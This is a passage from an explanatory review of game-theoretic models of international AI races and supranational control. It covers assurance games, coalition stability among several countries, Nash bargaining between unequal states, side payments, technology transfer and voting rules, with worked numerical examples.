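In the two-country game here, the switch for a treaty to refrain is also at 50 percent, because R is zero and 100 − 200h reaches zero at that point. A common body that gives each member a payoff of 45 lowers the switch to 27.5 percent. Joint ownership can therefore deter defection at levels of danger where a bare prohibition can't, because members have that payoff to lose. This advantage depends on the common body being reasonably safe, since members would do better to leave the technology unbuilt if the body's own chance of catastrophe were above 31 percent.

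In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues, someone still wins after both sides hold back. With two equal states and a winner who takes everything, a mutual pause is worth half the prize to each state on average, the same as a share in a common body that wastes nothing. But if its partner defects, a state that has paused still has its own programme and may win anyway, whereas a member that has handed its programme to a common body may be left with nothing.

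Countries are therefore more tempted to steal from a common body than to break a pause. At a danger of 15 percent, the two-country game becomes an assurance game only when the loss from the catastrophe is about 2.7 times the value of the prize, compared with 1.6 times in the first row for Roussel and colleagues' model. Models of restraint probably understate the danger needed to hold a common body together, unless its members keep some means of restarting their own programmes.

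### Is the race a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, another name for an assurance game. They assume, as people who want the United States to race usually do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

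Katzke and Futerman argue that if these premises are true, the race is extremely dangerous even for the winner. A rival that sees a decisive weapon coming has good reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Even if the state kept control, the system would give a few people enormous power over their own country, which might end liberal democracy there. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too.

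In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then cooperate if it is more than about 11 percent confident that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation could work even if verification is far from perfect.

Another example in the paper requires much more trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. It builds, because 10 percent is less than 20. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would hold back too. Even if the race is a trust dilemma, the level of trust needed can vary widely, from 11 to 90 percent in this paper alone.

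The argument about domestic power also has a weakness, because the officials who decide whether to race might expect to hold the concentrated power that endangers citizens. A model that treats each state as a single player leaves out this conflict between officials and citizens.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does. Safety work slows capability growth, so each state does as little of it as it can get away with. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and misalignment as a more distant one. But its payoff formula has no term for catastrophe, so the model's setup guarantees that racing is always the best choice.

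*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two other defenders of this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects any arms control agreement on superintelligence to be very unstable, because a country could easily break out of it and gain a decisive advantage. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison. A country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve to retaliate if attacked, but those who fear superintelligence believe that building it is the same act as using it. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

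#### The size of the danger

Ash's figure would be right if a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good. According to the post, however, human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future would be far worse than that. In the post's model, the prisoner's dilemma ends at the same point no matter how bad it is to lose the race.

However, the worse it is to lose, the more a country needs to trust its rival in order to pause. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the post's payoffs imply that a country should pause when it is at least 44 percent confident that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be at least 62 percent confident. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore cause a race even when neither country is in a prisoner's dilemma.

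#### The winner's advantage

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that AGI would give a decisive military advantage. James Fearon doubts this in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A state without AGI is still dangerous to invade if it can destroy some of the attacker's cities, and Fearon thinks it would have many ways to keep that ability, including smuggled weapons. If he is right, getting AGI first would not bring the kind of military leap that justifies panic.

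In the two-country game, a smaller advantage for the winner makes supranational control much easier. Suppose deterrence lets the loser keep 30 of the 100 unless there is a catastrophe. The game then becomes an assurance game at a danger of 15 percent instead of 27.5 percent. At a danger of 30 percent, the confidence a country needs that the other will join before it joins too falls from 78 to 21 percent.

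Fearon's argument also weakens part of the case for the trust dilemma. If AGI can't overturn nuclear deterrence, rivals have less reason to start a war to stop a country from building it. The danger of losing control of AGI would remain, but it would have to be large enough on its own to create a trust dilemma.

#### What governments believe

Countries act on the danger they perceive, and one sceptical government is enough to start a race. Suppose A believes h is 0.4 and B believes it is 0.1. B prefers national control whatever A does. A expects this, and because it would get −25 from competing and −40 from staying loyal, it races too, even though it believes the race is very dangerous. The same happens if both governments believe in the danger but each thinks the other doesn't. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger,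 knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater. Their evidence includes a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, the declaration on catastrophic AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. This shows that the subject has entered official politics, but it is weaker evidence about payoffs, because a government can sign a declaration or open an institute without giving up any lead. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership, as a sign in the other direction.

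Beliefs about the danger may change suddenly. According to another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the United States and China have a common interest in neither losing control of its AI systems, but a common interest doesn't produce an agreement by itself. Countries set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had made the risk of miscalculation obvious.

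## What happens when there are more than two countries?

An agreement between two countries must include both. With three or more, some countries can pool the technology while the rest stay out, creating a *partial pool*. *The Two-Stage Game Approach to Coalition Formation* (Hagen, von Mouche and Weikard, 2020) describes the usual model, in which countries first decide whether to join and the members then act as a single player against everyone else.

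A partial pool is *internally stable* if no member would do better by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would do better by joining. A pool lasts only if it meets both conditions. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) trace both to a 1983 article on price-fixing cartels.

A country that leaves a pool does so openly, and everyone then competes for the prize. Leaving is therefore less profitable than successfully seizing the technology, but harder to prevent, because inspectors have nothing to discover.

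### Five countries and a prize of 100

As another illustration from contest theory, suppose that five identical countries compete for a prize of 100 in the standard contest, and that a common body wastes nothing and poses no danger. A pool counts as one contestant, so if s of the n countries form a pool, m = n − s + 1 contestants remain. Each contestant nets 100/m² on average, and the pool's members divide their 100/m² equally.

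| Members of the pool | Contestants | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20 | – | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.25 | 25 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 | 6.25 | 4 |
| None | 5 | – | 4 | – |

If all five countries join the pool, nobody fights and each gets 20. If one leaves and the other four stay together, it faces a single rival and nets 25, while the four share another 25, or 6.25 each. A member of the pool of four can then get 11.1 by leaving, a member of the resulting pool of three can get 6.25, and either member of the last pair can get 4. At every pool size, a country gets more by leaving than by staying, so the pool shrinks until all five countries fight separately and get 4 each.

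The same figures show that outsiders have no reason to join. A country outside a pool of four would drop from 25 to 20 by joining, and two countries that formed the first pool would each drop from 4 to 3.1. The only stable outcome is therefore no pool, even though every country would get five times as much if all of them joined.

A pool that includes every country is easier to sustain when there are fewer countries. In a full pool of n countries, each gets 100/n, while a country that leaves always gets 25 because it faces one rival. With two or three countries, no member gains by leaving on its own. With four, a member gets 25 either way and is indifferent. Three countries can also build their pool one step at a time. The first two raise their payoffs from 11.1 to 12.5 each by joining, and the third then prefers 33.3 inside the pool to 25 outside.

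A governance loss makes these pools more fragile. The pool of four is stable only if the body wastes none of the prize. If a country leaves a pool of three, the remaining pair would still waste a fraction g of anything it won, so it fights less hard for the prize. The leaver nets 100/(2 − g)², and the three stay together only if g is below about 14 percent, far less than their break-even loss of 67 percent.

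### Why outsiders profit

A pool reduces the number of rivals for everyone, including countries that gave up nothing. When two of the five countries merge, their combined chance of winning falls from 40 to 25 percent, because they now compete as one contestant out of four. Their combined spending also falls, from 32 to 18.75, but they save less than the lost chance of winning was worth. Each outsider's chance of winning rises from 20 to 25 percent, and its average payoff rises from 4 to 6.25.

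A merger benefits its members only if it includes almost every country. Among five countries, a pair or a trio gets less together than its members would get separately, while a group of four gets more. Each of the four then gains 2.25, but the outsider gains 21.

Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*, find that the profitability of a merger depends on the number of contestants, the structure of the contest afterwards and how strongly spending decides the winner. The last of these matters a great deal for full membership. If r is the decisiveness of the contest, as in the two-country case, a country that leaves nets 25(2 − r). A full pool then survives single exits if

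n ≤ 4/(2 − r)

At r = 0.5, even a pool of three countries can't stay together. At r = 1.5, a pool of up to eight can, and at r = 2 there is no limit, because a lone outsider would spend everything it could expect to win. So a pool that would break up under a milder contest can stay together when the contest is very expensive to fight.

### How would the others react to an exit?

The unravelling depends on the other members staying together when one leaves. If a single exit dissolves the pool instead, a country that left would face a five-way contest and get 4 rather than 20, so it stays. The same is true for any number of countries.

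*When does universal peace prevail?* (Bloch, Sánchez-Pagés and Soubeyran, 2002) takes two assumptions about what happens when a player leaves a group from *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983). In the *gamma* model, the group breaks up into single players, while in the *delta* model the remaining members stay together. Hart and Kurz originally defined both as rules for forming groups. Under gamma, a group forms only if everyone in it agrees to exactly that membership, like a treaty that is void unless every named country signs. Under delta, a group consists of whoever chose it, like a treaty that binds the countries that sign even if others don't.

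The results on patience and the number of members also depend on this choice, because they assumed that all countries would fight separately after a defection. If the others stayed together, a country that seized the technology from a pool of five would get 25 in every later period, more than the 20 it gave up, so it would defect however patient it was.

Delta looks more natural for a supranational body, which would have staff, buildings and a charter, and which the remaining members would have little reason to close. If one of five countries leaves, the other four get 6.25 each if they carry on and 4 each if they disband, so a threat to disband isn't very believable. Grabisch and colleagues mention that Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol and the United States from the Paris Agreement, and neither treaty ended as a result.

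However, the four may be unable to stay together even if they want to, because each would gain by being the next to leave. Grabisch and colleagues describe an intermediate approach, from earlier work by Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis, in which a country thinking of leaving works out which others would leave after it.

In the five-country contest, this kind of foresight leads to a pool of four and one outsider instead of complete collapse. A pool of two would break up, since each member would get 4 on its own and only 3.1 in the pool. A member of a pool of three therefore expects to get 4 if it leaves, which is better than the 3.7 it gets by staying. A member of a pool of four expects that its own exit would make the whole pool break up and leave it with 4 instead of 6.25, so it stays. The first country to leave the pool of five can therefore count on the other four staying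 together. It gets 25, and every country would like to be in its position.

The gamma assumption may be more realistic if the body can't work without the country that leaves. If that country hosts the main data centres or makes the chips, the others may have nothing left to share.

### Coalitions in models of conflict

In the contest so far, each extra unit of spending costs the same. Bloch and colleagues study contests with *convex* costs, where each extra unit costs more than the last, so that spending r costs r²/2. Convex costs make a pool a stronger contestant, because several countries that each spend a little can match one country that spends a lot, at a lower total cost.

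If the members coordinate their spending, a pool of four beats a lone outsider two times out of three. Leaving is then less attractive than in the basic contest, but a country still gains by leaving a pool of five. With a prize of 100, it gets 22.2 instead of 20. In a pool of four, a country is again indifferent between staying and leaving, so the limit on full membership doesn't change.

If each member instead decides for itself how much to spend, members rely on one another's efforts. In this model, a group of four then spends no more in total than a single country. The table applies Bloch and colleagues' formulas to five countries and a prize of 100.

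| | Members choose spending separately | Members coordinate spending |
|---|---|---|
| Each country in a full pool | 20 | 20 |
| One outsider facing a pool of four | 37.5 | 22.2 |
| Each member of that pool of four | 11.7 | 13.9 |
| Each country if all fight separately | 12 | 12 |

An outsider gets much more against a poorly coordinated pool than against a well-coordinated one, but only if the pool stays together. The four members of a poorly coordinated pool get 11.7 each, slightly less than the 12 they would get separately, so they would rather break up. A country that leaves should therefore expect 12, not the 37.5 it would get if they stayed together. Members that coordinate well do better together, so the outsider can rely on them to stay. A well-run pool is a stronger opponent for a country that leaves, but it is also less likely to break up and lower that country's payoff.

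Bloch and colleagues use this to show that full membership can emerge without anyone imposing it. In their sequential game, one player proposes a group, which forms permanently if everyone in it accepts. Another player then makes a proposal to those who remain. If members choose their spending separately, everyone outside the first group prefers to stand alone. The first player foresees that standing alone would therefore start a fight among all five, so it proposes a group that includes everyone. This is the only equilibrium.

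The same procedure gives a different result in the basic contest, where a pool acts as one contestant and costs are not convex. There the first country does best to stand alone and gets 25, because the other four then prefer a pool worth 6.25 each to a five-way contest. Sequential bargaining therefore doesn't always produce universal membership, but it does when the countries left behind would be too weak as a group to stay together.

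Membership may depend on how the technology is used as well as on who gets the money. Bloch and colleagues model this as a contest over policy, with players placed along a line according to the policy they prefer. A losing player therefore cares who wins, and a group adopts the policy in the middle of its members' preferences. The players at the ends of the line have the strongest reason to leave a universal agreement, since its policy is furthest from what they want. Such a player gains by leaving if the others stay together but choose their spending separately, but not if the others coordinate their spending.

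All these models assume that the winning group divides the prize peacefully. Esteban and Sákovics (2002), in *Olson vs. Coase*, drop that assumption. In their model, three players compete for a prize, and two may ally against the third. If the allies win, they fight each other for the prize. One of their examples is the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ended in the Cold War.

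Costs are again convex, and each ally chooses its own effort. With three equal players and a prize of 100, each player gets 22.2 in an ordinary three-way contest. If two form an alliance, each ally gets only 15.1 and the outsider gets about 41. The allies put less effort into fighting the outsider because winning that fight is worth only 37.5 to each of them, since they must then fight each other for the prize, and because each leaves some of the effort to its partner.

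Esteban and Sákovics find that no two of the three players ever both want such an alliance, however strength is distributed. When the players are equally strong, even similar aims don't make an alliance worthwhile. In earlier models, where effort was fixed, alliances do form, so the result comes from letting allies hold back effort. Members of a common body therefore need to trust the rule for dividing the proceeds before they face an outside rival, because pooling leaves them worse off if they expect to fight each other afterwards.

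### Environmental treaties

Economists have studied partial membership most thoroughly in environmental treaties. In the standard model, each country benefits from its own emissions and suffers from everyone's. Members choose the emissions that are best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Grabisch and colleagues summarise three decades of this work. The early papers found that typically only two or three countries join. A later paper showed that, with the usual quadratic costs and benefits, at most four join, however many countries there are.

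One model has two types of country, one harmed by pollution and one not. Countries join or leave an agreement one at a time, and each does so if that would immediately improve its payoff. If leaving is free, a stable agreement never has more than two members. In a numerical example with four countries, the one that pollution doesn't harm gets a payoff of 3.1 if all four are members and 4.5 if it leaves. One of the other three then leaves too, so two members remain.

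Environmental treaties closely resemble the contest, but the reason for staying out is different. Members of an environmental treaty pay for a *public good*, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute, so an outsider gets the cleaner air without paying. Members of a technology pool stop fighting over a prize, so an outsider faces fewer opponents and has a better chance of taking the prize from them.

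An exit therefore does much more damage to a technology pool than to a treaty. In the treaty example, the country that leaves gains 1.4 and the other three lose 3.0 in total. In the five-country contest, the country that leaves gains 5 and the other four lose 55 in total, since each drops from 20 to 6.25. The other four would be better off paying that country 5 to stay.

But they can't pay everyone. Each of the five could demand the 25 it would get by leaving, which adds up to 125, and the pool has only 100. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations Applied to Debris* (Singer and Musacchio, 2010) applies this kind of test to treaties on space debris. A coalition can survive only if its total gains cover the sum of what each member would get by leaving alone. In the basic contest, where countries are identical, only coalitions of up to four members pass. In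 the paper's simulation of 12 unequal spacefaring nations, 1,280 of the 4,096 possible coalitions are stable once members can compensate each other. The best of them has six members and achieves 46 percent of what full cooperation would. Stable coalitions can therefore have more than four members, but the larger ones depend on differences between countries that the basic contest leaves out.

### Minimum membership

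Grabisch and colleagues list many remedies that economists have modelled, including transfers, trade sanctions, links to other issues and ratification thresholds. With a threshold, a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have joined. If all five countries must join for the common body to exist, a country gets 20 by joining and 4 by refusing, as in a treaty between two countries that both must sign.

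The threshold has to be exactly right. If four members are enough, one country can stay out and get 25. The other four stay in the pool and get 6.25 each, because one more exit would end the pool and leave them with 4 each. Lowering the threshold by one country, perhaps to make the treaty easier to start, therefore cuts the members' payoffs by more than two thirds.

A requirement for full membership also has to stay in force after a country leaves. The four remaining countries would prefer to amend the treaty and carry on, and a country that expects them to do so isn't deterred from leaving. Technical design could make the rule harder to change. If decrypting the finished AI model required keys from all the members, the others couldn't decrypt it after one left. The two-thirds rule in Forethought's plan wouldn't have this effect in a pool of five equal members, because four keys would be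 enough.

Requiring every key gives each member a veto over the whole project. A government could threaten to leave whenever it wanted a concession, and a lost key could shut down a technology that every member depended on. These risks add to the governance loss. Countries might accept them if they would otherwise face a five-way contest, but the risks would be hard to justify if members were unlikely to leave anyway.

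### Penalties and exclusion

A fine of 5 for leaving would be enough to keep five countries in the pool. For n countries the fine needed is 25 − 100/n, which is 15 for ten countries and always stays below 25. Shared danger can have the same effect. If one country's national programme would cause a catastrophe with probability h, then on the terms used for two countries, leaving is worth 25 − 125h. A 4 percent probability is then enough to keep five countries together, and 12 percent is enough for ten, if the common body itself is safe.

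Somebody has to impose a fine on a country that leaves, and the remaining members may not want the burden of doing so. Once the country has left, punishing it is worthwhile for them mainly if it might come back. The penalty could also be damage to the country's reputation, as Grabisch and colleagues suggest, which nobody would have to impose.

Exit costs also do nothing to bring countries in. In Grabisch and colleagues' example, an exit cost of at least 1.424 makes full membership stable, but pairs remain stable too. If countries consider only their next move, the process reaches full membership about 19 percent of the time and otherwise stops at two members. It reaches full membership only when the country unharmed by pollution is the first member and the exit cost keeps it from leaving. The other three then join. Countries that looked ahead would choose this path, because it leaves none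 of them worse off under the paper's way of sharing the gains.

In the contest among five separate countries, it is also true that no two gain by starting a pool, and a fine for leaving makes starting one even less attractive. Penalties on every outsider, including countries that never joined, give countries a stronger reason to join once a pool exists. But such penalties look more like coercion, and a pool of two or three countries may not be strong enough to impose them.

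Exclusion from benefits reduces what an outsider can gain instead of punishing it afterwards. Members might refuse to sell chips to an outsider or to buy what it produces with the technology. Suppose this lowers the value of the prize to the outsider from 100 to v. When it competes with a pool that values the prize at 100, it nets

v³/(v + 100)²

For five countries, this falls below 20 when v is below about 90, so the members need to take away only about a tenth of the outsider's prize. For ten countries, they need to take away about 35 percent. Members of a climate treaty cannot exclude outsiders from clean air, which is one reason to be more hopeful about technology pools than about climate treaties.

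Exclusion works less well if outsiders have an alternative. In *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence*, Kikuchi and Liu (2023) study two superpowers that each offer a *club good*, which many countries can use at once but which the club can withhold from non-members. Members share the cost, so each pays less as the club grows. Each small country joins one club or neither, depending on the cost, how close the club is to its own political outlook and how much it relies on the superpower. A superpower can attract more members by moving its club closer to their outlook, but the club then suits the superpower less well.

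Kikuchi and Liu use international payments as a real example. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments cut seven Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for cross-border transfers, and some of those banks turned to China's alternative. That system had 1,341 participating banks in June 2022, compared with more than 11,000 in SWIFT. A smaller club can therefore weaken the effect of exclusion even when it is a poor substitute.

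Rival clubs can also be stable, at least among four countries in the basic contest. If the countries form two pairs, each pair wins half the time and each country nets 12.5. A country would get only 11.1 if it left its pair and 8.3 if it joined the other pair, so none gains by moving. Each country would get 25 if all four formed a single pool, but both pairs would have to agree to merge.

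## How are gains and votes divided, and what if countries are unequal?

Identical countries can split a common body's proceeds equally, but unequal countries have to bargain. The usual model of bargaining, published by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, starts from each side's *outside option*, which is what a country gets if it refuses or leaves the agreement. The *surplus* is whatever the agreement produces beyond the two outside options combined. In the *Nash bargaining solution*, each side gets its outside option plus half the surplus.

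Suppose a common body wastes 10 percent of the prize of 100, which leaves 90 to divide. If A and B are identical, each would net 25 from a contest, so cooperating creates a surplus of 90 − 50 = 40. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two countries' gains over the contest. Here each country gets 25 + 20 = 45, and the product of the gains is 20 × 20 = 400. A split of 50 and 40 gives gains of 25 and 15, and a product of 375. These numbers are illustrations from standard contest and bargaining theory.

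### When one country is stronger

Suppose that each unit of effort costs B three times as much as it costs A, perhaps because A makes the chips and B has to smuggle them in. In the standard contest, A exerts three times as much effort as B and wins 75 percent of the time, and each spends 18.75. A nets 75 − 18.75 = 56.25, and B nets 25 − 18.75 = 6.25.

Pooling is still worthwhile, because it yields 90, compared with a total of 62.5 if the two countries act separately. Each country gets what it would expect from a contest plus half of the 27.5 surplus, so A gets 70 and B gets 20. But A would refuse an equal split, because 45 is less than the 56.25 it expects from a contest. A treaty that required equal shares would therefore fail, even though both countries could gain from a different one.

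| B's cost compared with A's | A's chance of winning | Outside options (A, B) | Surplus | Bargain (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 50% | 25, 25 | 40 | 45, 45 |
| 2 times | 67% | 44.4, 11.1 | 34.4 | 61.7, 28.3 |
| 3 times | 75% | 56.25, 6.25 | 27.5 | 70, 20 |
| 9 times | 90% | 81, 1 | 8 | 85, 5 |

A accepts an equal split only if B's costs are no more than about twice its own. The surplus also shrinks as the gap in costs grows, because a one-sided contest wastes less. When B's costs are nine times A's, B hardly tries, A doesn't need to spend much, and the contest uses up only 18 of the 100. A common body that wasted 20 percent would then leave the two countries with nothing to gain. So a very strong country might reject supranational control because its rivalry with the weaker one wastes so little.

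Nash's solution is a reasonable guess at the outcome, but any split that gives A between 56.25 and 83.75 leaves both countries better off. If A could make a single final offer, it might keep nearly all of the surplus.

A small shared danger would make A much more willing to compromise. If, as before, a catastrophe destroys the prize and each country loses a further 100, A's outside option is 56.25 − 156.25h, where h is the probability of catastrophe. This falls below 45 once h passes about 7 percent, provided the common body itself is safe.

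The uneven bargain also makes B more likely to defect than A. If either could seize the whole 100 from an unprepared partner, B would give up only 20 a year to do so. B needs a discount factor of at least 0.85 to keep cooperating, compared with 0.69 for A and 0.73 for identical countries.

### Side payments

A treaty can keep shares formally equal if the weaker country, B, compensates the stronger one, A, separately. If each gets 45 from the body and B pays A 25, A ends up with 70 and B with 20. Any payment between 11.25 and 38.75 leaves both better off than a contest would.

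The payment can be something other than money. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that a country with advanced AI could share: resources for building it, such as chips and data; access to finished systems; and part of the financial proceeds. These differ in how easily the giver can take them back. A country that provides access to an AI model over the internet can cut it off at any time, which is one reason Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing. Chips already in another country are much harder to take back, but the recipient could use them to compete with the giver.

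Side payments are especially useful when dividing the prize reduces its value. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen, 2009) gives an example in which half of an asset is worth only a quarter of the whole. Two equal countries would then rather toss a coin for all of it than take half each. Income from AI is easy to divide, but control over how an AI system behaves may not be, because a compromise between two designs could be worse than either. One country could get its preferred design and pay the other for agreeing.

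Urpelainen argues that countries sometimes in effect toss a coin by sending a dispute to arbitration. In one count of 451 arbitrations between states from 1789 to 1990, 225 had a clear winner and only about 30 ended in a compromise. Arbitration works if the loser cares about its reputation. It would be a risky way to allocate a technology that gave the winner lasting power over the loser.

### Why a country may not believe a promise of future shares

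A bargain reflects countries' outside options, meaning what each could get without a deal, at the time they make it, but pooling the technology can change those options. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. Urpelainen describes it as a situation where an agreement acceptable to both sides exists but won't last, because one of them will eventually break it.

Suppose A promises B 20 a year, and B closes its own programme when it joins. If B later tried to restart, competing would cost it nine times as much as it costs A, up from three times before the closure. A could then demand new terms, and the bargain would move to 85 for A and 5 for B. B expects this and stays out, because 5 is less than the 6.25 it can get on its own.

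The stronger country, A, has the opposite worry if membership lets B catch up. Once the two are equal, B can demand 45 a year. A would have kept getting 56.25 without the agreement, so it loses 11.25 in every later year and wants compensation at the start. Ignoring discounting, if the agreement lasts more than three years after the first, even giving A all of the first year's 90 isn't enough. B would have to pay the rest from its other income. B would gain far more than this in later years, but it can't use those gains to pay A if A doubts B will keep its word.

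Urpelainen finds that stronger enforcement can keep weak countries out of negotiations, even though it would make promises easier to believe. In a model of countries that jointly provide a public good, the powerful ones set the terms and every country must spend resources to negotiate. If the powerful countries can enforce anything, they will impose exploitative terms, and weak countries that expect this won't come to the talks. The powerful countries may do better with weaker enforcement, because it convinces the others that the terms will be tolerable.

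### Would a leader sign?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* asks when an AI leader would give up a race that it expects to win. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, two powers consider an agreement to restrict AI development, which they would verify with tamper-resistant devices on AI chips. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning a race is worth U, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w is a country's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, the country prefers the agreement when

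U(1 − d)w < 1

The paper takes U = 1.5 and d = 10 percent as a reasonable example. With these values, countries already in the agreement stay unless one thinks its chance of winning is more than 74 percent. The paper treats signing as the same decision, except that the leader starts with a better chance of winning. It concludes that even a leader with an 80 percent chance might join.

In the paper's own example, this leader wouldn't join, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 percent instead of 10, if winning were worth less than about 1.39, or if the laggard's concessions made the agreement at least 8 percent more valuable to the leader. These changes are modest, so the conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on U, the value the leader places on winning. If U is 2, the risk has to be above 37.5 percent for the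 leader to join, and according to the paper, U could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a country that values territory and resources in proportion to their size.

The model also makes racing look worse than it probably is by treating defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that countries would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI.

### Sharing technology with an armed rival

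Members of a common body may learn the technology as well as share the income, so a leader must also consider what a rival would do with the knowledge. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a leader and a laggard with equal resources but different technology. Each divides its resources between arms and consumer goods, and better technology makes a country more productive at both. With probability σ there is peace, and each country consumes what it produced. Otherwise they fight over all the consumer goods, and each gets a share equal to its share of the arms. Before they arm, the leader decides whether to give the laggard its technology.

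The gift makes the laggard produce more goods, some of which the leader can expect to win, but it also makes both countries arm more. A very backward laggard produces nothing but arms, because it gains more by taking the leader's goods than by making its own. A slight improvement in its technology then buys only more arms and leaves the leader worse off. This is the case when the laggard's productivity is below

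(1 − σ)/(3 + σ)

of the leader's. The cut-off is one third if conflict is certain and one seventh if there is an even chance of peace.

A complete transfer is larger, so it can benefit the leader even when the laggard starts below the cut-off. The table shows results from Camacho and colleagues' formulas for a leader with a productivity of 100 when conflict is certain.

| Laggard's productivity at the start | Leader's payoff if it keeps the technology | Leader's payoff if it shares everything |
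|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 50 |
| 12.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 42 | 50 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 50 |

The leader refuses to share with any laggard below 12.5. Camacho and colleagues call this a "low-technology trap", because the countries that most need the technology are the ones that can't get it. The trap is larger if the laggard can't make full use of what it receives. If it could reach only 60 percent of the leader's productivity, the cutoff would rise to 22.5. A better chance of peace makes the trap smaller.

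In *Partners and rivals*, by contrast, a strong country has most reason to avoid a nearly equal partner. The results differ because the leader in that model dislikes losing its relative position, whereas the leader here cares only about its own consumption and so has little reason to keep an already well-armed laggard from becoming productive. This second model suits a long rivalry over income. It suits AI less well if a country that catches up could go on to disable its rival, because the model covers only one period and the laggard never overtakes the leader.

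Camacho and colleagues tested the theory with patents that inventors from one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018, treating sanctions as a sign of possible conflict. For patent flows from leaders to laggards under sanctions, their main estimates imply that doubling the technological gap is associated with about 6 percent fewer patents. Doubling the laggard's own patents, their measure of its ability to absorb technology, is associated with about 17 percent more. Both results fit the theory, but they are only indirect evidence of what governments would do with a technology like AI, because most patents have little to do with weapons and companies file them abroad for commercial reasons.

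### Voting rules

Members of a common body have to keep making decisions, such as which uses of the technology to allow and whom to admit. Under unanimity, the others cannot impose a loss on any member, but any member can block a decision until the others give it something. Majority rule is faster but can leave a minority with nothing. In a pool of five equal countries that wastes nothing, any three could vote to split the 100 among themselves. If every majority is equally likely, each country still expects 20 on average, but it has a 40 percent chance of getting nothing. Countries could avoid this risk by fixing their shares of the money in the charter and using majority votes for other matters.

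Strong countries may want votes in proportion to their contributions, but a country's influence over decisions isn't proportional to its votes. If country A has 52 percent of the votes and country B has 48, B has no influence under simple majority rule. If decisions need two thirds of the votes, each country has a veto, just as it would under unanimity.

The result also depends on what happens when a vote fails. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers an arrangement in which AI chips run only under rules that expire unless certain countries renew them. If all of them must agree, each can hold out for concessions, as with a model that needs every member's key. If a single signature is enough to extend the old rules, a country that has publicly agreed to stricter ones could secretly keep some of its chips on the old version. With three blocs and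 majority approval, two could refuse to renew the rules unless the third met their demands. A possible compromise is for the chips to fall back on basic rules that permit most ordinary uses but not frontier research.

Inside the body, this fallback works like an outside option. If a failed vote shut the technology down and neither country could leave, A and B would both get zero if they disagreed. Under Nash's solution, they would then split the 90 equally, no matter how strong A was before joining. A country that expects 70 would therefore want the charter to guarantee its share or set a fallback that preserves it.

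Urpelainen finds that linking issues in a negotiation between two states can't hurt either one, since each can refuse the deal. With more than two states, rival groups may use such deals against each other and leave every state worse off, unless decisions require unanimity.

### Countries that want different policies

Members may also disagree about how to use the technology. In *International Unions*, Alesina, Angeloni and Etro (2005) model countries that decide whether to make certain policies jointly. Joint decisions are useful when one country's policy affects the others (a *spillover*), but each country can no longer choose the policy it likes best. This trade-off determines which countries join and how many policies they share.

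In an example that is not from the paper, five countries want an AI project to devote 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of its computing power to safety, respectively. Joining is worth 15 points to each country, and each loses one point for every percentage point between the common policy and its own preference. If all five join and vote, the middle preference of 20 percent wins. The countries that wanted 0 and 40 percent each lose 20 points, so they leave. If the body instead lets members choose any level within 10 percentage points of the common one, those two lose only 10 points and stay. However, a looser policy may deal less well with the spillovers.

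Alesina and colleagues similarly find that uniform policies make a union smaller, and that flexible rules reduce the problem. Uniform policies can also keep out new members. If the countries that want 0, 10 and 20 have already formed a body, its policy is 10. Admitting the other two would move the policy to 20, so the country that wants 0 has a reason to keep them out.

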